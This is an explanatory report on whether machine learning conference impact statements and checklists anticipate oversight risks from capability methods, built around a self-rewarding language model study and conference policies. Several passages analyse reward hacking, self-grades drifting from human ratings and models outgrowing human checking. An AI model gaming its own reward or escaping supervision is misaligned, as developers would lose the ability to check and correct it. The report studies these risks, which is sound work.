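# How well machine learning impact statements anticipate the safety risks of capability methods

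## What are impact statements meant to anticipate?

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper about the work's possible effects on society. Machine learning researchers began writing them in 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's largest meetings, started asking for a "broader impact" section in every submitted paper. Advocates of the idea had in mind mostly harms from the use of finished products, such as lost privacy, lost jobs and faked video. But a new method for making models more capable can also make them harder for people to supervise, regardless of how they are later used.

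*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, describes a method of this sort. The researchers trained a language model, a program that produces text, on scores that the model gave to its own answers. Developers more commonly have people compare answers and train the model on their preferences. Yuan and colleagues argued that this limits models to human level, and that "superhuman agents" would need "superhuman feedback". On a public leaderboard judged by another model, GPT-4, their model's answers beat those of a strong competitor 9.94% of the time after the first round of training and 20.44% after the third. The model also became somewhat better at grading. Its choice between two answers matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% by the third round.

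The authors then had to say what could go wrong. They wrote that safety would be crucial for such models and that future work should focus on it. They disclosed that no safety criterion explicitly constrained the reward in their experiments. They hoped that "in the best case" the model would grow safer with each round, because its grading improved. They mentioned reward hacking only under "Limitations", as something it would be good to understand. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure.

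This is candid, and a reader learns of a real gap. It is harder to say what the reader could do with it.

### From submission to publication

Yuan and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose 2026 round shows roughly how the conference handles papers. Authors uploaded an anonymous paper of up to eight pages by 28 January. Reviewers assessed it between 12 February and 12 March, and ICML aimed for three reviews of each paper. Authors could then respond in writing but could not upload a revised paper. ICML scheduled decisions for the end of April. If a paper was accepted, its authors prepared a final "camera-ready" version and could adopt the reviewers' suggestions as long as the essential content stayed the same.

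The impact statement goes through review with the paper. It appears at the end, before the references, and doesn't count toward ICML's page limit. One question on the review form covers whether the authors have adequately discussed limitations and potential negative societal impact. Reviewers must have research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and two published papers as a primary author. ICML doesn't require a background in the study of social effects, and it expects each reviewer to handle five or six papers. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 24,661 submissions to the main track and 6,552 acceptances. At three reviews per submission, that would be about 74,000 reviews.

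All of this happens late in a project. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the NeurIPS rule with older forms of scrutiny. Funding bodies and institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, review a plan before the work begins, whereas a conference reviews a finished project and can intervene only afterwards. By then the work is often already public, because authors may post a preprint (a public version that nobody has yet reviewed) at any time. Yuan and colleagues posted theirs without an impact statement in January 2024, six months before the conference met, and anyone could copy the method in the meantime.

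### The 2018 proposal

A group of computing researchers led by Brent Hecht did the most to make the case for involving peer reviewers. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted as a blog in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) asked reviewers to insist that authors consider every reasonable impact of their work, both positive and negative. They complained that computer scientists already make predictions about society, but only optimistic ones, and compared this to a medical literature that describes the benefits of a treatment and leaves out the side effects.

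The comparison also gave Hecht and colleagues an answer to the objection that nobody can foresee the uses of a technology. Researchers who promise benefits are already reasoning under that uncertainty, and Hecht and colleagues wanted them to do it rigorously. They added that many uses are predictable, and that the threat of driverless vehicles to jobs, for example, was obvious years ahead. This answer works well for a grant proposal that promises many social benefits, but less well for a paper that claims only a better benchmark score, as many papers about training methods do.

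Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to require that claims of harm be supported by research or reputable journalism. If a paper's harms seemed to outweigh its benefits, the researchers were to describe technology or policy that could reverse this. A paper with a net negative effect could still be published, but reviewers would reject one that misrepresented its effects, such as a paper on predicting illness from social media data that never mentioned privacy. Hecht and colleagues preferred that researchers change the design itself. In their example, the inventor of a new system for distributing small paid tasks online, work known for very low pay, should try to design it to counteract low pay or, failing that, name the wage laws it would need.

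The proposal was lenient at first about how far ahead an author must look. As one starting threshold, the group suggested that authors should address a relevant harm if the media had given it significant attention. A reviewer can apply that rule in a few minutes, but it is a poor rule for foresight, because somebody else has already noticed any harm that newspapers have covered. None of the proposal's worked examples concerns people's ability to supervise a computer system. The closest is research on data storage and graphics processors, which is as general in purpose as a training method, but the group wanted the researchers to discuss the loss of privacy when companies hoard data.

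Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found three aims in the proposal: to make impacts more transparent to the research community, to encourage reflection, and to encourage research on mitigation. They found the intentions of the NeurIPS organisers more ambiguous, and Prunkl and colleagues likewise complained that the organisers had given little explanation of the statements' precise purpose. This vagueness makes the results harder to judge, because a statement can meet one aim without meeting another. An author can reflect seriously but publish a bland paragraph, and a frank paragraph can inform its readers without leading anyone to work on mitigation. Neither reflection nor transparency requires the author to be right about the future, as anticipation does.

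Prunkl and colleagues thought researchers could spot the limits and technical risks of their own technique early because they know it well. But they also thought that the later uses of foundational research are hard to foresee, and that computer scientists seldom have the training to trace social effects. That lack of training probably matters less when the harm is a loss of supervision, because researchers can notice that a model is grading its own work without a background in social science. They still cannot know who will adopt the method, or how capable a model it will be used in.

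### Supervision during training, oversight afterwards

In this report, a *capability method* is a technique that is meant to make models more capable or cheaper to train and is not tied to one application. *External supervision* is a training signal from outside the model, such as human labels, human ratings or independent checks of the model's answers. *Oversight* is people's ability to see what a model is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct or stop it. *Oversight risk* is the risk that a method weakens oversight of the models trained with it.

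External supervision shapes a model while it learns, whereas oversight also has to work on the finished model. People can supply both, so the two are easily confused, but a developer can drop one and keep the other. The self-grading experiment, for example, began with 3,200 conversation examples written by people and 1,630 grading examples, which the researchers kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings. After that, the model's own scores determined which answers it learned from. But Yuan and colleagues still used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions and decide when to stop a training run.

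The researchers then compared each new version's answers to 50 instructions with those of a baseline model. Three of them judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and they preferred the later versions by a growing margin. Most of the external supervision was gone, but people could still read the model's output, judge it, and discard the model if they disliked what they read.

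That is limited reassurance, because fifty ordinary instructions are unlikely to reveal a rare fault. More importantly, blind comparison works only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the stated reason for the method was to go beyond human level. Conversely, people can label every example a model learns from and still be unable to tell why the finished model behaves as it does. Removing external supervision is therefore a reason to look for oversight risk, but it does not establish that the risk is there.

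### Four questions to put to a forecast

Almost any author can be right about harm by being vague enough. "This technology could be misused" is never false. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements from NeurIPS 2020, found that authors varied widely in how specific they were, and that some declined to go into consequences on the ground that everything depended on the application. A test of anticipation has to separate such remarks from forecasts that somebody could check or act on. Four questions do most of the work:

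1. Do the authors name the mechanism of harm, the steps by which the method leads to it?
2. Do they say under what conditions the harm arises?
3. Do they offer a measurement that would detect it, or a safeguard against it?
4. Did they write before the harm was widely known?

The self-grading paper meets some of these criteria but not others. On mechanism, Yuan and colleagues noted that the reward had no safety criteria, but they did not fully explain how this could cause harm. Under "Limitations", they asked in what circumstances reward hacking might occur, without proposing an answer. They suggested safety evaluations to measure the risk and, as a safeguard, having the model grade its own answers for safety too. That safeguard has the weakness it is meant to address, because a model that misjudges what is safe would train itself on its misjudgements. On timing, they wrote of "so-called"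 reward hacking, which suggests that their readers had already heard of it.

Their own results suggest they could have done better with what they knew. Between the first and third rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, and they noted that length is known to go with higher estimated quality. The grading had also begun to level off. In the third round, the model still ranked a whole set of answers in the same order as people did in 14.3% of cases, and the share of its top-scored answers that people also ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. These are small changes in a single experiment, but they would have supported a warning that if training continues after the grading has stopped improving, the model may learn to get higher scores rather than give better answers, for instance by writing at greater length. The warning could have added that developers should compare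 the model's scores with blind human ratings after every round and stop when the two diverge. This would have given a mechanism, a condition and a measurement without counting toward the page limit.

The timing question is the hardest of the four to answer cleanly, because a harm can be familiar in general but new in a particular case. Reward hacking was a well-known concern by 2024, but how it would arise in a model that grades itself was still an open question. An author who explained that would deserve credit for foresight, but not one who only repeated the general concern.

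### Correct forecasts and useful ones

A forecast is correct if the harm occurs as the authors described. It is useful if it leads someone to act differently, such as when the authors add an evaluation or change the design, or another group starts on a remedy. A useful forecast may never come true, because the warning can lead to a safeguard that prevents the harm. Anyone who scored forecasts only by whether the harm occurred would count that warning as a miss.

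The opposite also happens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes later work by Wu and colleagues, who argued that self-rewarding training neglects the model's ability to judge, and that this leads to reward hacking as the rest of the model improves. The concern in the "Limitations" section was sound. Wu and colleagues had the model grade its own grading as well, and they corrected for the preference for long answers. This may well make for a better model, but it doesn't restore external supervision. Nor is there any sign that the earlier caveat prompted the work. A judge that stops improving also limits performance, which is reason enough to fix it. Research on the approach has continued, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) provides theory for a version in which the reward for an answer is the (log) probability that the model assigns to it.

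The two versions of Yuan and colleagues' paper partly show whether writing the impact statement changed anything for them. The preprint already had most of the safety passage, under "Limitations". For the published paper, they moved it into the impact statement, added the disclosure about the reward, and qualified their hope that safety would rise with "in the best case". These changes made the passage more candid. The published version also reports a fourth round of self-training, which took the leaderboard score to 22.97%, but it still leaves the safety evaluations to future work.

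## What do conferences ask authors to disclose, and does it include risks to oversight?

What authors must disclose has depended on where and when they submit. NeurIPS was the first to require impact statements, but it dropped the separate section in 2021. ICML first required the statements in 2024, the year it published Yuan and colleagues' paper, and they moved their safety passage into one to comply. The rule would also have let them paste in two sentences supplied by the organisers and not mention safety.

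### NeurIPS replaces its section with a checklist

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of the "potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit. In an FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said they could write that the discussion was "not applicable" if a paper was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. For theoretical work, the organisers suggested the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

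In the call, NeurIPS warned that it might reject a submission for ethical reasons regardless of its scientific quality, for example if a method reinforced unfair bias or had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". But when authors asked whether it could reject a paper solely on the basis of the Broader Impact section, NeurIPS said no. These positions are compatible if the first applies to the research and the second to the section describing its impact. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the announcement of a workshop at the conference, likewise described the statement and the new ethical criteria for reviewers as two mechanisms.

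Authors could easily have missed this distinction. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that NeurIPS would accept a flagged paper only if a second set of reviewers, with expertise in ethics, assessed it positively. An author who frankly described a serious harm might therefore have drawn attention to a reason to reject the research.

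The next year's program chairs replaced the section with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that feedback on the 2020 rule showed that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in discussing it. The chairs also wanted authors to consider these matters while they were still writing, so they built the checklist into the paper template. They hoped to "place minimal burden on authors". The checklist covered reproducibility and limitations as well as societal impact, and authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection.

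These reasons are sensible, but the change made discussion of harms compete with experiments for space. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, and the discussion counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged but did not require authors to use the extra space for societal impacts. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes the result as an impact statement that NeurIPS encouraged but no longer required, with a focus on negative consequences.

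The chairs also said that ethics reviewers would comment on flagged submissions, but that only the program chairs could reject one on ethical grounds, and only "in extreme cases". Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that NeurIPS had not previously published what its ethics reviewers were looking for. Their guidelines asked authors to consider the wider context of their work and to comment on its "foreseeable applications".

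A fuller Code of Ethics followed in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (2023), Bengio, Luccioni and Raji wrote that researchers can often minimise harm through better practice, such as clearer documentation and more purposeful release of models and datasets. This is good advice for releasing a dataset, but it helps less when a paper's contribution is a training recipe, because anyone who reads the paper has the recipe.

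### ICML adopts the requirement

ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist into a set of guidelines for its 2023 conference, including a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. For 2024, ICML required an impact statement, which it described in almost the same words as the 2020 NeurIPS call.

ICML also lets authors use a supplied text verbatim instead of writing their own impact statement when the implications of a paper are "well established when advancing the field". Authors who use it state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The wording has barely changed since 2024, when it lacked the "of". Jessica Hullman, who had worked with Nanayakkara on the study of NeurIPS statements, found the text slightly amusing in *A suggestion on how to improve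 the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Hullman thought it expressed what authors would be thinking anyway, that their work matters enormously to society but there is no space to say how.

ICML encourages authors to consider whether anything deserves discussion, because their impact statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review. For 2025, ICML added a paragraph explaining how that review works. The review divides powers in the same way as at NeurIPS. ICML also made the statement optional for position papers, which argue for a view, although these seem a natural place to discuss consequences.

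### The rules in force in 2026

The third large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), has had the least strict policy. For the round that closed in September 2026 and the one before it, ICLR required authors to read and acknowledge its Code of Ethics, but recommended an ethics statement only to those who felt that their paper raised questions under the code. In the code, ICLR expects contributors to discuss the wider impacts of their work "whenever necessary", which leaves authors to decide when that is.

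| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required on societal impact | A checklist answer with a short justification | An impact statement | Acknowledgement of the Code of Ethics |
| Separate section | Optional | Required | Optional, up to one page |
| Does the discussion use up page limit? | Yes | No | No |
| Least an author can write | "N/A" and a reason | The supplied text | Nothing |

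NeurIPS has tightened its checklist in some respects. In 2021, authors could leave it out of the published version of an accepted paper. The 2026 template makes it part of the publication, and NeurIPS rejects without review any submission that lacks it. Authors who answer "no" or "N/A" on broader impacts must explain why their work has no societal impact or why the paper doesn't address it. One or two sentences are enough, and NeurIPS still says these answers are generally not grounds for rejection.

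ICLR now requires authors to disclose how they used AI tools, but it does not require them to discuss how a new training method affects the models trained with it.

### Exemptions for general methods

All of these rules apply to capability methods in principle, but in practice authors have always been able to avoid them, though the wording that allows this has changed.

The 2020 exemption was the broadest. It depended only on a paper's applications, so a technique general enough to improve almost any model qualified. By 2022 NeurIPS had narrowed it. That year, NeurIPS told authors in its checklist guidelines that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". It asked them to point out any direct path they saw to a negative application, even if it was not specific to their work. For example, a team that improves the quality of generative models might mention that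 people could use its approach to make deepfakes (faked images or video) for disinformation. But a team with "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that the algorithm could help people train deepfake models faster.

NeurIPS keeps this pair of examples in the 2026 template. Read literally, the second only excuses authors from describing one remote chain of events, and a generic algorithm may still have other effects worth reporting. But an author rushing to finish the form before the deadline will probably conclude that training methods are exempt.

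NeurIPS has also removed other parts of the 2022 advice from its 2026 template, including the sentence about foundational research. It now tells authors that they "could" discuss ways to mitigate negative impacts, rather than that they "should". It also cut an example about theoretical work on fairness, in which authors might "caution against overreliance on mathematical metrics" and show how this can go wrong. Losing that example is a real loss here because it concerns a measure that misleads the people who trust it, and a paper on a model that grades its own work needs a very similar warning. An author can give the fairness warning without guessing who will use the theory or for what.

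ICML's exemption is in a separate policy, *Research Ethics*. Under this policy, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated with the proposed methods", as well as those of applications and data, and discuss them thoughtfully. They need not "comprehensively" address risks that fall outside the reasonable scope of the research, particularly those from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

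This policy exempts less than it seems to. It covers what other people might do with a method, but authors still have a duty to address risks that come from the method itself. However, ICML also provides a statement that authors may copy when the implications of their work are well established. An author could argue in good faith that a well-known problem, such as reward hacking, needs no further discussion, and so never address how it arises in their particular method.

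### One method under each rule

Suppose a team with no product in mind develops a method in which a model writes its own practice problems, answers them, grades the answers and trains on those it graded highest. No person or outside program checks the grades after the first round. Benchmark scores rise, but the team also has people rate a small sample of answers and notices that the model's grades began to diverge from the human ratings in the last round.

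In 2020 the team could have told NeurIPS that it foresaw no particular application and stopped there.

The paper would need a more carefully considered answer under the 2026 NeurIPS checklist. Its method has no direct path to a negative application, because a loss of oversight is not an application. But NeurIPS also tells authors to consider harms that could arise when people use the technology as intended and it gives incorrect results. Wrong grades that train a model into bad habits are one such harm. Authors should also consider harms from technology that is functioning correctly, which could include a model that has improved until people can no longer check its answers. NeurIPS suggests, but does not require, safeguards such as "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time", which is the closest any of these rules comes to addressing the supervision of a self-training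 model.

Two other checklist items would lead the team to disclose relevant facts. Under limitations, authors should point out strong assumptions and say what would follow if these failed in practice. This method assumes that the model's grades track the quality of its answers, and the team has evidence that this assumption is starting to fail. Under another item, authors should describe any language model that is an important or non-standard component of their method, so the team would have to report that the model grades itself. A conscientious team would disclose most of what a reader needs to see the oversight risk, but would not have to explain how these facts create it.

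The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has a section on safety, but its definition fits risks to oversight poorly. It asks contributors whether they can foresee anyone using their work to "harm, injure or kill people", whether through direct application, side effects or misuse. "Side effects" could cover self-grading, but to connect self-grading to an injury, the team would have to imagine a later model, a company that deploys it, and an accident that better supervision would have prevented. The section on security mentions "serious accidents", which need no ill intent, but only those caused by deployed applications. The section on deception covers people who use a technique to defraud or impersonate others, but not a model that misleads its own developers.

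The most useful wording is NeurIPS's more general instruction that authors communicate "the known or anticipated consequences of research". The drift in the grades is a known consequence because the team measured it.

A NeurIPS reviewer who noticed a risk to oversight could raise it in two ways. The first is to flag the paper for ethics review, since the review form lists "Safety and security" among the major concerns. But NeurIPS tells reviewers that requesting an ethics review means the concern, if substantiated, would justify rejection, and few reviewers would go that far over a training method. The second is to skip ethics review and raise the matter with the area chair, the senior researcher who handles the paper. NeurIPS recommends this for clear-cut problems, such as a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method", and the remedy can be as mild as a revision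 before publication. This route would fit oversight risk better if the example extended beyond dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. A model can escape supervision without anyone misusing it.

At ICML the team could paste in the supplied text. If it read the ethics policy as well, it would find the best wording of any conference for this purpose, because the absence of an outside check on the grades is plainly a risk "directly associated with the proposed methods". A worried reviewer would get much less help. ICML has six categories for flagging a paper:

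- **Discrimination, bias and fairness.** ICML's example is a hiring algorithm. The category would apply only if the model's grades favoured some group of people.
- **Inappropriate potential applications and impact.** The examples are human rights and weapons. The word "impact" could cover a loss of oversight, although nothing in the description points that way.
- **Responsible research practice.** This is about consent, documentation and the approval of studies on human subjects. It might apply to how the team treated its raters.
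- **Privacy and security.** ICML's example concerns data that could identify individuals.
- **Legal compliance.** ICML mentions copyright and lists eight practices banned under the European Union's AI Act, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. All eight are uses of AI systems on people.
- **Research integrity.** This covers plagiarism and fraud, and such cases bypass ethics review and go to the program chairs.

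Only the second category could plausibly cover risks to oversight, and a reviewer would have to read it broadly to include them. ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS code, which treats safety as a separate area, but did not give safety its own category.

ICLR includes "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications" among the topics for its optional statement. "Methodologies" would cover the self-training method if the team chose to write about it. Ethics reviewers probably would not see the paper, judging by an earlier policy. In 2023 ICLR sent concerns about potential ethical biases in methods and models to the program chairs and brought in the ethics committee only if there was deployment or immediate harm, and a new training method usually involves neither.

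Every current rule gives a team a suitable place to report a risk to oversight. ICLR does not explicitly require the team to report it, and at NeurIPS a team that left it out would need to write a sentence or two of justification. Only ICML's ethics policy gives a critic firm grounds for saying that the team should have written more.

### Can authors assess foundational research?

The exemptions make sense for optimisation algorithms. A faster optimiser helps everybody who trains a neural network, whether to fake a video or to find tumours in a scan, and its inventor knows no more than the reader about who will use it for which purpose. If conferences required impact statements for this work anyway, many papers would carry much the same paragraph about deepfakes. Authors would waste time writing it, and reviewers would learn to skip the section, even in the rare paper where it contained something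 useful.

Hullman raised a related objection to impact statements in general. Advocates say that the consequences of research are not obvious and require careful reflection, yet they expect good answers from people who have never considered them before. Hullman suggested that authors instead discuss impacts in the related work section, by citing existing critical research. One reader replied that authors would then copy the same few citations from paper to paper, and that new research may have no critical work to cite. The second point is serious for capability methods, because the first paper on a technique comes out before anybody has had a chance to criticise it.

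These arguments concern how a method will be used, but some risks can be studied without predicting its uses. Whether an optimiser contributes to a deepfake depends on what other people do with it, but in the self-training example the problem starts in the team's own experiment. The team knows who checks the grades. It can measure how often the model and human raters agree, and whether agreement falls from one round to the next, without predicting who will adopt the method. Nanayakkara, who read a draft of Hullman's post, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before deployment, which seems right for properties of their own method.

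This reply has limits. A team can measure drift in the model it has trained, but not in a model a hundred times larger, where people would worry about it more. Drift also matters little if nobody relies on the model's grades, so judging how serious the risk is still requires the forecasts about use that the reply was meant to avoid. It is fair to ask authors for the measurement and the conditions under which they made it, but much less fair to ask them for a prediction about the world.

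A requirement to disclose risks to oversight could also apply to almost every paper, because almost any advance in machine learning produces more capable models, and more capable models tend to be harder to check. If that counted as a risk of the method, every optimiser paper would need a paragraph on oversight and the boilerplate would return. A workable rule would cover methods that change how people supervise or inspect a model, such as removing human ratings, but not methods that only speed up the same training, such as a faster optimiser. Some methods would be hard to classify, such as one that keeps the human ratings but needs far fewer of them. Still, ICML already makes roughly this distinction by referring to risks "directly associated with the proposed methods", and NeurIPS came close to it with the fairness example that it later cut.

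## What have authors written, and why do they leave risks out?

The impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 are the best record of what authors write when a statement is required. Every accepted paper included one, the organisers gave little guidance, and authors had few earlier examples to copy. Two research groups studied the statements, one by reading a sample closely and the other by counting simple features of the whole set.

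### Themes in 300 statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues put the accepted papers in random order and began reading their impact statements without a fixed list of topics. One of them sorted similar passages into themes, and the group met periodically to check the sorting. They stopped at 300 statements because new ones were adding almost nothing new, then counted how many mentioned each theme.

| Theme | Share of statements | A benefit authors mentioned | A harm or weakness authors mentioned |
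|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Correcting biased datasets | Genetic risk scores that work best for people of European ancestry |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | Fewer errors in self-driving cars | Methods that lack robustness |
| Privacy | 19.3% | Processing data on the user's own device | Cheaper surveillance |
| Interpretability | 10.3% | Models that are easier to diagnose | Agents whose behaviour people cannot explain |
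| Environment | 10% | Less energy spent on training | The carbon footprint of a method |
| Labour | 6.3% | Higher productivity | Lost jobs |

Authors mentioned efficiency more often than any of these (30%), usually as something good in itself.

These shares include every mention of a topic, whether or not the author was warning about it. An author who promised to reduce bias counts the same as one who feared making it worse. Some authors also meant statistical bias, and Nanayakkara and colleagues could not always tell which meaning they intended. So fewer than 24% of the statements warned of unfair treatment, but the study doesn't give the exact number.

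None of the themes is oversight or loss of control, though related material appears across them. For example, 20.7% of the statements included advice on using AI safely and effectively, such as checking that a method's assumptions hold or having a person check its outputs. A human check is a form of oversight, but this advice is for people using the finished system.

One team, whose method trains groups of agents, for instance to run swarms of delivery drones, came much closer to identifying a safety risk. They warned that people might be unable to interpret what an individual agent was doing, which is a risk to oversight that comes from the method itself. They then discussed fairness.

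Other statements may have mentioned oversight even though it did not become a theme. A theme needed enough similar passages to form a group, so an isolated remark could have ended up under interpretability or safe use. The sample is also too small to rule out a rare concern. Even if none of the 300 sampled statements had mentioned oversight, as many as 1% of all the statements, or about 19 papers, could plausibly have done so.

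### Counting all 1,898

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They classed 185 (10%) as opt-outs, meaning that the authors in effect declined to write a statement. The opt-out rate was 25% in Theory and 24% in Optimization, but only 2% in Applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the exemption for theoretical and general work.

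The 10% opt-out rate depends on judgement calls. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement over 60 words was a genuine attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones themselves. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would have made the rate about 7%, and counting all of them about 11%. The 60-word rule is a larger weakness, because a statement can easily exceed 60 words while discussing only benefits.

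The median statement was 138 words long. The shortest was two words ("Not applicable") and the longest, in the paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337. Statements in Theory and Optimization averaged just under 120 words, compared with a little over 200 in Applications. Length indicates effort fairly well but foresight poorly, because an author can name a mechanism and a way to measure it in a hundred words, or write a thousand without doing either.

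Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors favoured positive impacts. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Words meaning "strength" appeared about twice as often as words meaning "limitation" (1.3 times against 0.6), and only 37% of statements contained any synonym for "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, since an author can promise better healthcare without using any of the listed words. But the result agrees with that of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read statements and found that some authors described only benefits and others added a single caveat at the end.

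Both groups studied the final versions of accepted papers, so their findings probably make authors look better than they should. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote the conference's program chairs as saying that about 9% of submissions had no impact section and that most had one of about 100 words. Accepted papers that lacked the section had to include one before publication. The contents of impact sections in rejected papers are mostly unknown.

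### What "safety" meant

The word "safety" appears 202 times in the 2020 statements. Some statements may use it more than once, so at most about 11% of them contain it. We can't tell from the count whether an author was warning of a danger, promising to reduce one or denying that there was any, or what kind of danger the author had in mind. In the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, safety came up in connection with self-driving cars, where the worry is a crash.

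Researchers now often use "safety" more narrowly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. By that definition, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. An author who wrote "safety" in a 2020 statement was therefore probably not thinking of a model that escapes supervision.

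Even in the narrower sense, "safety" covers much besides oversight. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 113 were mainly about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models on tasks that are hard for them to check). Two were mainly about control, and 761 were about interpretability, which can support oversight but also has other uses. These figures describe the papers' topics, not the warnings in them, but they suggest that counting mentions of "safety" in today's statements would be a poor way to measure concern about oversight.

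No published study appears to have counted how often impact statements mention oversight or loss of control. Ashurst and colleagues released their dataset, so someone could do this for 2020. They would have to read the matches from any word search, because a search for "supervision" would mostly return uses of the standard technical term "supervised learning". The count might also be of little use for judging the methods that matter most now, since few papers in 2020 proposed having a language model grade its own work.

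### Checklists at a language conference

Submissions to the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a leading meeting for research on language technology, include a 23-question checklist. One question is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In 2025, EMNLP published the answers for accepted papers. In the most recent large study, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists of 3,214 papers and report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work.

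"Dismissed" is a strong word for what these authors did, because the 53% figure appears to combine "no" with "not applicable". Jinnath and Zhao counted only 223 "no" answers with justifications to assess among the main track's 1,809 papers (about 12%), so most of the 53% presumably chose "not applicable". That answer may be lazy, but it may also be right, for example in a study of a dead language's grammar. An author who answers "no" is admitting that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not claiming that there are none.

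Authors who answered "no" to a question were supposed to explain why. On the question about risks, 17.1% of them left the explanation blank, compared with 3.1% on the question about whether they had disclosed their use of AI assistants.

Jinnath and Zhao counted any "no" justification of ten words or fewer as inadequate, though they acknowledge that an answer that short can be good. By this measure, 44.9% of the "no" justifications across all the questions in the main track were inadequate. The share of papers that discuss risks may also be lower than the share of "yes" answers, because some authors who said that they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not check how common this was.

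EMNLP also requires a section on limitations, and nearly all papers include one. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) examined papers from EMNLP and its sister conference ACL. Only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted since the section became mandatory in late 2022 lacked one, and all 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025 had it. Jinnath and Zhao studied the checklists of those same EMNLP 2025 papers, so the authors who passed over risks did write about limitations.

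One reason must be that EMNLP requires a limitations section but accepts "no" as an answer about risks. Limitations are also easier to write about, since authors are describing a study they have just finished. For oversight risk, the distinction between limitations and risks matters less than it seems, because a weakness in how a method supervises a model is also a limitation of the method. A study of impact statements alone would have missed, for example, what Yuan and colleagues wrote about reward hacking.

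### Individual answers

The NeurIPS checklist produces similar answers, although there is no comparable count. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) answers "NA" on broader impacts and explains that work on such abstract questions is unlikely to affect society for better or worse. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which analyzes how researchers select models, says the work has no obvious or direct links to harm. Both answers satisfy the rule and may be correct.

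But a paper can give a fuller answer to the same checklist. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), which concerns systems that learn to build and use tools, also foresaw no immediate harm, but it pointed readers to a section on the future risks of deploying such systems and the precautions that research on self-improving systems should take. Self-improvement is closely related to this report's subject, and the checklist didn't mention it by name. One example cannot show how often papers discuss such risks, but it does show that they can do so when answering a checklist.

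### Statements on AI music

A small study of music research lets us compare optional and mandatory ethics statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) first examines the 2024 meeting of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, which offered authors an extra page for an ethics statement. Of the 133 papers, 37 (28%) included one. Six of those statements only reported that a review board had approved the project, and two others did not discuss ethical implications either. The other 29 (22% of all papers) discussed what the work might do. Thirteen of them mentioned copyright and eight mentioned job losses.

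A second music conference, on new instruments and interfaces, makes the statement mandatory. Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of the 50 papers there that mentioned AI or machine learning. Most authors wrote about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, largely because the conference asks about them. Authors therefore probably wouldn't volunteer much about oversight under rules that hardly mention it.

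### Two hours at the end of the project

Why authors leave risks out is harder to determine from the statements themselves, so the most direct evidence comes from asking them. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The great majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than three quarters believed that the statements had no influence on reviewers, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

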